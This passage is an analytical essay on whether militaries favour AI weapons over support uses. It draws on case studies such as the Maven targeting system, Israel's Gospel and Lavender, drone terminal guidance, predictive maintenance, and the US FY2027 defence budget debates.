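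This fits Rosen's theory but does not prove it. The Air Force's need for drone pilots grew by 76 per cent between 2013 and 2018, and that growth alone may have helped. In 2014 GAO recommended that the Air Force analyse whether flying drones affected promotion, but by 2019 the Air Force had not fully done so. Drone pilots also still had few of the staff posts that officers need for their development. In 2018 the Air Force needed about 60 per cent as many drone pilots as fighter pilots, but had 83 staff posts for drone pilots and 330 for fighter pilots.

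In December 2025 the U.S. Army announced an AI and machine learning specialism whose officers will work on battlefield decisions, logistics and robots (*Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*, 2025). If Rosen is right, it matters most whether these officers reach senior rank, and that will take years to find out. Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) restates his view that major innovations happen mainly in peacetime and often take decades.

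### Selling a programme

Programme managers have good reason to report optimistically, because they cannot show that a technology works if the programme is cancelled first. Lin calls deliberate distortion "strategic misrepresentation", but adds that a manager may also sincerely believe the optimistic story. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is happening. In 1961 the US Army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus anti-missile system. After several redesigns, one operational site opened in 1975 and closed within months.

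Anyone with a project to sell has this incentive, whether the project is a weapon or a radio. It favours weapons only if buyers find them more appealing, as DARPA's director assumed when he added applications for each service to the Strategic Computing Initiative.

Support systems may also lack advocates. Every service uses communications, navigation and supply networks, so no service regards them as its own. Schneider found that joint programmes, which several services share, almost never won enough support to last more than a few budgets. In the years before 2022, US Cyber Command oversaw only about $600 million of the Pentagon's $40 billion budget for cyber and information technology, and most of the rest stayed with the services. The command then successfully lobbied for legislation that gave it control over the cyber budget from 2024. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, was the sort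 of champion Rosen describes, but Congress changed the rules, as Posen would expect.

### Threats to authority

A new technology can also take decisions away from the people who must approve it, as American captains feared radio would. War on the Rocks describes Air Force leaders resisting automation that takes control from pilots, while the Army, whose officers do not define themselves by flying, has been more open to it.

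Militaries may be especially likely to resist support uses, because communications and planning software change who knows what and who decides, whereas a better gun usually leaves the chain of command unchanged. But some weapons threaten authority too. Katherine Epstein's history of the torpedo describes how guns and torpedoes competed for longer range, which raised the possibility that small vessels would displace the battleships on which naval careers depended. The US Navy could therefore have resisted radio and torpedoes for the same reason, a threat to officers' authority and careers, which had little to do with whether either was a weapon.

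### Uses that depend on later inventions

Lin observes that early forecasts tend to emphasise a technology's direct uses, because the indirect ones depend on inventions and organisations that do not exist yet. He cites Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2024 that electricity's most important military use had not been to electrocute enemy troops. She listed more important applications, including radios, radar and satellites, but also precision-guided munitions and the electronics that keep stealth bombers in the air.

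Hicks's list shows that this cause does not consistently favour weapons, since guided weapons also needed decades of complementary innovation. Early forecasters should therefore have missed them too. If this is the cause, people should overlook whatever comes late, and that fits the historical record better than the other explanations do. Railway enthusiasts of the 1830s foresaw moving troops but not feeding them at the far end, although both are logistics. Officers who praised the telegraph did not foresee the large-scale interception that wireless made possible. Both mistakes can be explained without vanity, career interests or a taste for weapons.

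### Why a weapons-heavy budget can be right

These explanations often depend on a budget showing what an armed force thinks is important. Lin estimates that the Pentagon gives less than 1 per cent of its $384.3 billion for procurement and research in fiscal 2026 to innovation led by local units, and comments that "Budget figures inevitably reflect priorities". But he recommends local innovation for equipment that costs between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much as a ship. A thousand such items might cost no more than one warship, so even a generous programme could take a small share of the budget.

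Budgets may lean towards weapons because businesses already pay to develop much of what armed forces need for support, such as databases, maps, telephones and stock control. An armed force can buy the finished product for a fraction of the development cost. Torpedoes have no civilian market, so governments have to pay for nearly all of their development. Schneider found very few successful innovations, the Predator among them, that American defence companies had started without a requirement from the Pentagon.

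Armed forces have relied on this division of labour before. Before 1914, the War Office subsidised lorries but left hauliers to pay most of the running costs. Ding and Dafoe describe how the US Army preferred direct current for its coastal forts before 1898, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems became expensive, and the Army eventually adopted the civilian standard.

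A budget can differ greatly from a forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an armed force has 10 units of money. Support software costs 1 unit and yields 10 units of military benefit, and further spending on support yields nothing. A weapon costs 9 units and yields 6 units of benefit.

| How the force spends its money | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 on software, 9 on the weapon | 16 |
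| 10 on software | 10 |
| 9 on the weapon, 1 unspent | 6 |

The right way to divide a budget depends on how much the next unit of money would add. A force with 10 units of money might get 10 units of benefit from the first unit it spends on software and nothing from any more, while each unit spent on a weapon adds about two-thirds of a unit of benefit. The force should then spend 90 per cent of its money on the weapon, even though software provides 10 of the 16 units of benefit. An analyst who read this budget as a forecast would conclude that the force valued weapons nine times as highly as software, when its officers might have ranked software first.

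### When the argument fails

The argument depends on software delivering its full benefit for the purchase price alone. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that the software still costs 1 unit but yields 10 only if the force spends another 5 on training, usable data and new staff posts. Otherwise it yields 2.

| How the force spends its money | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| 1 on software with no preparation, 9 on the weapon | 8 |
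| 6 on software with full preparation, 4 unspent | 10 |

The 90 per cent weapons budget is now a mistake, and would be a bigger one if the 4 unspent units could buy anything useful. But if the software yielded more than 4 units without preparation, the weapon would again be worth buying, ignoring the unspent money.

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz distinguishes between the money an innovation requires and the organisational change it requires. Commercial software can require little money but a great deal of organisational change. Ding and Dafoe similarly argue that an armed force has not adopted electricity just because it has bought a dynamo.

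Data can be expensive too. Lin describes an experimental American program for spotting missiles that developers trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about a quarter of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence in its wrong answers. The program's full cost would have included collecting the missing images.

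The argument also fails for support equipment that has no civilian market. Businesses will not develop jam-resistant military radios, missile-warning satellites or codebreaking on their own. Schneider and Macdonald's complaint about communications and early warning concerns this kind of equipment. Even where civilian products exist, armed forces do not always buy them. Schneider describes many civilian inventions that militaries bought only after a war or another shock.

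The claim that nobody else will develop weapons is also weaker than it used to be. New defence companies now invest private capital in systems before any government orders them. If these companies succeed, governments may be able to buy some weapons as cheaply as they buy software.

### Telling bias from a division of labour

Because the same budget can come from good judgement or bad, an investigator has to look at other evidence as well. The most useful kinds are these:

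| Evidence | If the division of labour is working | If the force is biased towards weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian support tools | Units get them soon after businesses do | Units go without them for years |
| Support equipment with no civilian market | The force pays for it | The force cuts it to protect weapons |
| Training, data and specialist posts | They grow along with the software | The software arrives without them |
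| Internal estimates of value | Planners rank cheap support uses highly | Planners leave them out or rank them low |
| Unexpected extra money | It goes where it adds most | It goes to weapons while units lack basic support |

Research and procurement budgets leave out most of the third row, because armed forces usually pay for training and staff from other accounts. A force could spend heavily on adopting software without most of that spending appearing in its equipment budget.

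The War Office's lorry scheme fits the middle column, since the army spent little on lorries but planned its transport around them. Future Combat Systems fits the right-hand column, because the Army underfunded a network that it could not simply buy from civilian companies. Transportation Command's outdated 1990 planning tools are harder to place, because the slow purchasing behind them may have delayed weapons just as much. Settling that would require knowing how long the same purchasing system took to deliver a missile.

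## Where has AI mattered in war so far?

Armed forces have used AI heavily in three recent wars: Russia's war against Ukraine, Israel's war in Gaza, and the war against Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The best-documented uses are finding and choosing targets. Most of the numbers come from commanders and companies with an interest in what they report. The main exception is predictive maintenance, which Congress's auditors studied closely. They found that the American services had barely adopted it.

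### How Maven finds targets

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main AI decision-support system, software that sorts information and proposes options for a human commander. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir builds it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes roughly these steps:

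1. The software puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the label.
4. The software lists the aircraft or guns that could strike the target and compares them by time, distance and fuel.
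5. An officer chooses one and orders the strike.
6. The staff watch the result on drone or satellite feeds.

Analysts could also use Anthropic's language model, Claude, to question the data in plain English. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that staff had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Both were describing their own programme, and neither figure was measured.

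American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven but does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. In 2003 the United States also hit hundreds of targets in Iraq on the heaviest opening day, without Maven. The total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and on Iran's defenses, and no public estimate separates out how much Maven contributed.

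In earlier tests, Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and it did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training images.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the help of more than 2,000 staff.

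Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. This makes the claim more credible than a sales pitch, but it has several caveats. The corps achieved the result in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the cell of 2003 was fighting a war. Probasco did not publish details of how the corps used the system because it was still in service, so outsiders cannot check what "performance" covered. The comparison also seems to count only the members of one cell but everyone who supported the other. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who worked on the software.

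The corps was slow to reach the 20-person result. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, and dates the result to 2022. In between, developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises. When soldiers noticed that changes in the weather were making the image recognition worse, the developers adjusted it. The corps gained most after it had reorganised its work around the technology, as factories did with electricity.

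The evidence therefore suggests that AI greatly reduced the labour needed to process ground targets in exercises with engineers on hand, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were the right ones.

### Gaza, Minab and the missing check

Israel has an AI system called Gospel that recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, and another called Lavender that marks people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that a machine produced 100 targets in a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army had once found 50 in a year.

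No independent body has audited either system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. The officers said that a sample check had found about one in ten wrongly marked, and that people often approved a target after about 20 seconds. If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of those marked were not militants even by the army's own standard. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

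The worst known error of the Iran war happened on its first day, when American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard base. Counts of the dead, most of them children, range from 156 (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) to at least 175 (Breaking Defense, *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and that outdated intelligence caused the error. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

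Whether AI was to blame is still disputed. Military Times reports that former officials blamed people for feeding old data to Maven. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cited three sources who had told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify the intelligence, and that officers ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software worked on this point, and officers ignored its warnings because of pressure for speed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The official total for the first day presumably includes the school.

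Another error followed a correct detection. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes this attack and also examines Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm to civilians there, and harm rose. The link between Maven and this rise is weak, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified and Washington had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Still, the findings do not support the hope that better detection alone would protect civilians.

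### Command and planning

Maven has spread well beyond targeting cells. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and a Pentagon official put the number above 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Headquarters staff use it to track friendly forces, summarise intelligence reports and draft possible courses of action. Ukraine's Delta system similarly combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map.

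A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent in a month during the 38-day air campaign against Iran. Peak daily use of language models rose 4,425 per cent and at one point reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that such models process. CSIS's figures imply roughly 80,000 users that spring, so this comes to about 250,000 tokens each, or about what a very heavy civilian user gets through in a day. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that several combatant commands use planning software made by Lackey's company, Onebrief, but it does not measure the software's effect either.

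AI may have sped up the search for targets in Iran much more than the scheduling of the aircraft that attacked them. American air campaigns normally run on a 72-hour cycle, in which planners agree on a list of targets, match weapons to them, assign aircraft and tankers, and write the order for the day's flights. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that staffs had recently been compiling the target list with spreadsheets and slides. They found no AI system that managed the whole cycle, though secrecy limited what they could learn.

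American forces hit 13,000 targets in the 38 days, but the effect on the war is unclear. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites a claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, that the campaign had met its military objectives in less than forty days. By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted". In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking passage through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Planners in the 1930s made a similar inference when they estimated a city's collapse from the tonnage of bombs.

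### Intelligence in the cockpit

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, described the largest reported gain in communications. On the first day of the Iran war, his staff realised that Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger from threats that American intelligence already knew about. The intelligence was Top Secret, and a person needed 20 to 30 minutes to turn it into a Secret version that crews could have. Air Force Times (2026) reports that, with AI tools, nine crew members got the usable part into cockpits in two to three seconds, while people supervised the process instead of handling each message.

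Conley said that his command had data showing the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". The command has not published the data, so the number of aircraft saved is unknown. The claim is still plausible, because a missile battery can fire many times in 20 minutes and language models are well suited to removing classified details from messages. The tool is also used purely for support, which makes this case valuable evidence.

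In electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radio links, much of AI's visible effect has been defensive. Ukrainian and Russian engineers use it to keep drones flying when jammers block the pilot's radio link or the satellite signal.

### Drones that finish the flight alone

Drones now do most of the killing in Ukraine. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) attributes that figure to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister. The figure covers drones of every kind, and human pilots steer many of them by video, so it doesn't measure the use of AI.

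The pilot's difficulty comes at the end. As the drone drops towards its target, hills and buildings block the radio signal, and jammers near the target are strongest there. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Last-stretch guidance, which engineers call terminal guidance, tries to solve this in four steps:

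1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the screen.
2. The software marks the target with a box, and the pilot confirms it.
3. A small computer on the drone follows the shape inside the box from one video frame to the next.
4. The computer steers towards the shape, even if the radio link fails.

Soldiers who use these drones like them. One told Martyshchenko (2026), in a report for Radio Svoboda, that the AI could spot a target a kilometre away before the pilot did. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A gain of that size would be one of AI's largest effects in any war, but no public trial has compared drones with and without autonomous navigation against similar targets under similar jamming. Both armies also have drones without AI that trail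 a thin fibre-optic cable, so they have no radio link to jam. AI guidance should get credit only for its advantage over these drones, whose cables limit their range and can snag.

Full autonomy is rarer. The Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported in September that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, and Kryzhanivska (2026) adds in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Neither source gives a hit rate.

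### Ammunition and spare parts

AI has had the least effect on logistics, at least as far as public evidence shows. With Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps found targets so quickly that its artillery could run out of shells sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would forecast ammunition demand from the targets already in Maven, collect data on each unit's stocks, draft the order and plan the deliveries. Parts of it may be in development. The main obstacle is data, much of which sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep in their own formats. The units' regular supply reports also have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The Prussian staff had a similar imbalance in 1866, when it planned the army's advance well but its food supply poorly.

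Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, a list of papers by American officers, supports the same conclusion. Most of the papers propose uses, and the summaries report only one measured success, the Gulf War planning tool DART. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, mentions, without giving results, that the military has since applied Maven to logistics and disaster relief.

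Predictive maintenance has a much better record of evidence. Armed forces traditionally service equipment on a fixed schedule or wait until it breaks, and the Pentagon spends about $90 billion a year keeping its ships, aircraft and vehicles working. Predictive maintenance works differently:

1. Sensors record the condition of a part, such as its vibration or temperature.
2. Software compares the readings with those that came before earlier failures.
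3. It prompts the crew when the part is likely to need attention.
4. Mechanics replace the part before it fails, and leave sound parts alone.

In 2002 the Pentagon told the military services to start using predictive maintenance, which forecasts when parts will fail. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit for Congress, found that twenty years later they had not fully implemented it on any weapon system within the audit's scope, which excluded drones and the F-35 fighter. They had done much of the early work, and the US Army had fitted the technology to all its Apache and Black Hawk helicopters. But the Army did not regularly use the forecasts on any of its aircraft to replace parts or put off scheduled work, which is how the technology saves money. The Navy had tested the maintenance prompts with the crew of one ship, the USS *Mason*.

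Army officials credited predictive maintenance with possibly preventing an Apache accident, and a commander said the early warning might have saved two lives, according to Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* The auditors found organisational obstacles to its use rather than a failure of the technology. The services had about 29,000 fewer uniformed maintainers in 2021 than in 2007, mechanics were overworked, and units often could not order a part until the old one broke.

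GAO made 16 recommendations on predictive maintenance, and seven were still open in January 2026. Six of the seven concern measuring or monitoring results in the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force. Those services therefore still could not show how much predictive maintenance was worth, more than two decades after the first policy on it.

### Is target-finding a weapon?

Maven, Gospel, Lavender and terminal guidance all process information, and all exist to produce strikes. The verdict on the weapons-bias claim depends heavily on where they go:

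| How one counts target-finding and guidance | Where AI's largest reported effects then lie | What follows for the weapons-bias claim |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Mostly in support, through intelligence | Anyone who expected AI to matter mainly as a weapon looked in the wrong place |
| Weapons | Mostly in weapons, through faster and more accurate strikes | Attention to weapons was justified |
| Mixed | In the mixed column | The rest is too thin to rank support against weapons |

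There are reasonable arguments for the first two rows. The time savings Cukor describes came from gathering and sorting data, which is ordinary intelligence work, before anyone chose a weapon. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also relied on Maven to help choose the weapons for each attack. That makes Maven resemble the dreadnoughts' electrical fire control, which turned measurements into shots.

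Maven as a targeting tool is best described as mixed, because its intelligence and strike steps are parts of one process. In that case, the recent wars do not firmly support the weapons-bias claim or refute it, since the conclusion reverses depending on how Maven is counted. Among the remaining uses, the strongest claim is for cockpit warnings, a support use, but it rests on a general's word. Fully autonomous weapons have no published results for comparison.

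Even if target-finding counts as support, not everyone who expected support uses to matter most would be right. Nearly all of the gain would come from intelligence, and very little from logistics, which advocates of support uses often put first.

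## Where are defence establishments placing their AI bets?

The United States publishes more about its military AI plans than other large powers do, so one can compare its defence department's strategy with its budget request. The projects in the strategy are mostly tools for planning, simulation and office work, while most of the money requested was for data centres and drones. By early December 2026 Congress had approved hardly any of that money.

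### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set out seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Each has a single leader, reports progress monthly and had to show a first result within six months. Because the memorandum describes each project in only a sentence or so, the classes in this table are partly guesswork.

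| Project | Group | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Probably weapons |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help to manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes | Mixed |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better and faster simulations | Support |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Mixed |
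| Project Grant | Intelligence | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" | Unclear |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Commercial AI models for three million staff | Support |
| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | AI agents for administrative work | Support |

An AI agent is software that carries out a series of steps by itself. The name Swarm Forge suggests drones, but the project's description would also cover jamming or deception. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. Nobody can build a missile that fast, so the project probably concerns things engineers can change quickly, such as the software that lets a drone recognise a new type of vehicle.

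Excluding Project Grant, the list has three weapons projects and three support projects if the two mixed projects count as weapons, or one weapons project and five support projects if they count as support. Neither count shows a strong lean towards weapons, although Hegseth's language leans that way. He wanted AI to make American forces "more lethal and efficient" and to "compound the lethality" of the military.

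Hegseth's descriptions of the seven projects don't mention logistics. Agent Network could plan supplies for a campaign, and Enterprise Agents could process orders for spare parts, but Hegseth promised neither. DARPA also left logistics out of its showcase applications in 1983, but planners later found that it was one of the best uses of early AI.

The seven projects are only part of the programme. Hegseth also gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three projects of its own, and he put further initiatives in a classified annex. By April the Pentagon was requesting extra money for the Pace-Setting Projects, and the uses it listed included maintenance and sustainment, cyber operations, intelligence reporting and manufacturing. Logistics therefore had a small place in the plan, although it was not one of the headline projects.

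The memorandum also covers the complementary innovations that AI needs. It gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, and anyone who refused a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office had seven days to justify the refusal. Each service chief and combatant commander had to appoint an officer to develop AI and fighting methods together. New commercial models were to reach users within 30 days of public release.

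Future funding is meant to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how much it helps their mission. Usage is much easier to measure than benefit to the mission, which favours a chatbot with three million potential users over a tool for a few thousand mechanics.

### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. Of this, $1.1 trillion was ordinary annual funding and $350 billion was one-time money that it hoped Congress would approve through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the combined request for buying and developing equipment at about $757 billion.

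Nearly all the money labelled for AI and autonomy was in the one-time part. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". The first five items below make up Drone Dominance, a $53.6 billion programme.

| Item | $ billion | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles | 16.9 | Weapons, with some scouts |
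| Defence against drones | 14.4 | Weapons |
| "Contested logistics" | 13.5 | Support |
| "Collaborative autonomy", software that lets drones work together | 4.5 | Mixed |
| Training, staff and exercises | 4.3 | Complementary to the rest |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 | General |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 | Classified |
| Extra money for the Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 | Mostly support |

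Less than a third of the Drone Dominance money was for buying drones. A quarter was for logistics, including leased sites, thousands of container platforms and commercial transport that could move drones without military ships or aircraft. Planning supply alongside the weapon improves on the Prussian preparations of 1866, but the logistics money was for supplying drones, and little of it would use AI to supply anyone else.

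Excluding computing infrastructure, weapons make up about 55 per cent of the remaining $56.5 billion, or 63 per cent with collaborative autonomy included. Logistics and the Pace-Setting Projects come to about 25 per cent. The request therefore gives weapons more weight than the strategy does.

Infrastructure was the second-largest programme, at $46 billion. The Pentagon complained that its organisations bought graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in small disconnected clusters. It wanted to own shared data centres, with regional centres near the combatant commands and computers in containers that could travel with troops. The same computers can run a targeting model or a spare-parts forecast, so nobody can classify this spending by use in advance. Robert Kahn's 1983 draft for DARPA also favoured general technology, but Kahn was funding research, whereas the Pentagon in 2026 was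 largely buying capacity to run models that private companies had already developed.

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, bringing the total for drones and drone defence to over $74 billion. That total includes the MQ-25, an unmanned support aircraft that refuels other aircraft and gathers intelligence.

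The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which was in charge of Drone Dominance, was very new. Trimble reports in *Debrief* that it started in late 2025 with about $225 million, and that the Pentagon then asked for $54.6 billion for it, roughly 240 times as much. Few organisations could spend such an increase well in a single year, though the Pentagon described Drone Dominance as a multi-year investment.

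### What Congress did with the request

The one-time money was in doubt by June, when two senior Republicans on the Senate committee that writes spending bills, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, indicated that the Senate would not pass another reconciliation bill for defence. Freedberg (2026) reports in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would in that case consider giving up some "exquisite weapons" to protect low-cost autonomous ones.

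Michael's choice is a useful sign of priorities because he wanted both options. He put cheap drones ahead of expensive traditional weapons, reversing the order Schneider found in the services' past choices. Michael is a civilian appointee, so his choice fits Posen's theory. But both options were weapons, so we can't infer how he ranked either against support.

In October Hegseth asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money to build autonomous and robotic systems, including "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems" that year and millions in later years. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance, but cautions that the budget documents don't settle whether the two are the same money. They probably are, at least in large part, so adding them together would probably count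 the same drones twice. The Pentagon had placed the whole $53.6 billion in its reconciliation request in April, and Hegseth's figure is close to it.

By the middle of November the reconciliation bill had almost no chance of passing. Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Rogers thought a smaller one would have to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

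The Senate's Republican appropriators had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of their draft bill, allows one to compare what they kept:

| Programme | One-time money requested, $ billion | Added to the annual budget in the Senate draft, $ billion | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-year missile contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 | 94% |
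| Golden Dome missile defence | 17.5 | 9.4 | 54% |
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | 5.0 | 9% |

The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and $2 billion for a joint task force that defends against drones. The draft provides $6.2 billion in total for drones and drone defence under that heading. The senators also found $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters that the Pentagon had requested as one-time money.

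The senators thus favoured established weapons over new ones, because the war with Iran had run down missile stocks and missile factories need steady orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money discourages private companies from investing in new production. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. If the Pentagon was slow to spend that money, a new organisation with a budget 240 times larger would probably have been slower. The $13.5 billion for drone logistics was part of the same programme, so a cut of this size would shrink the support money along with the weapons.

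None of these figures was law. The bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is a draft for the committee's own use. Government funding was due to expire on 11 December. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that neither chamber had finished its annual spending bills and that a stopgap funding bill was the most likely outcome. Senator Mike Rounds expected one lasting until February or March.

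A stopgap funding bill matters more for AI than for most things the Pentagon buys. By default, it keeps most funding at existing levels and excludes new programmes, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. Existing programmes can therefore continue, but an organisation that had $225 million the year before cannot start spending billions. The White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes, including $5 billion for Golden Dome, more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, a new class of battleship, and various missile and counter-drone programmes.

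On 3 December the Senate's majority leader took a first step towards combining a stopgap funding bill with the annual defence policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that would pay to replace used munitions but could block money for offensive operations against Iran. The full-year defence budget remained unsettled.

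### Planning software without a budget line

The money for command and planning software is much harder to trace. Lackey complained in July that the $87.6 billion emergency request the White House sent Congress in June had no dedicated funding for the AI software that the president's directives required. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", without further detail. Lackey discloses that his company, Onebrief, sells such software.

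The budget documents for 2027 partly support him. No item in the $102.5 billion technology section is named for command or planning software, but some of that software is inside other programmes. Collaborative autonomy includes "mission control" software for drones. Part of Golden Dome's $17.5 billion is for a single command and control system linking its sensors and interceptors, though there is no separate figure for it. The Senate draft adds $170 million for the Army's air and missile defence software. In October the trade news site C4ISRNet reported that the Army had picked nine companies to build its next command and control software.

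Lackey also explains that such a line is rare because the Pentagon's special budget category for software is still a limited pilot. Commands buy most of their planning tools from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training, fuel and repairs. That isn't necessarily bad for software, because a headquarters can buy a licence from these accounts without persuading Congress to start a new programme, and a stopgap budget does less harm to a purchase the headquarters has made before.

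Software must compete for money with flying hours and fuel, which are hard to cut in wartime. In 2026, the war with Iran drained the accounts that fund them, and the Navy cut training exercises and flight hours. The Senate draft sets aside $1.7 billion to cover an expected fuel shortfall in 2027. A commander short of fuel may well postpone buying even a useful software licence.

Lackey's facts are therefore better supported than the conclusion he wants readers to draw. A missing budget line doesn't show that the Pentagon neglects planning software, since Maven is already in wide use. But without a budget line, nobody outside the Pentagon can add up what it spends on such software, and no official has one to defend when money runs short.

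### Chinese contracts

China publishes no comparable budget, so researchers count procurement notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done most of the English-language work.

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and found the PLA asking for software to combine data from many sensors, find targets and help commanders make decisions. Those are support and mixed uses. Because the researchers chose to focus on these areas, their results cannot show whether the PLA wanted such software more than it wanted autonomous weapons.

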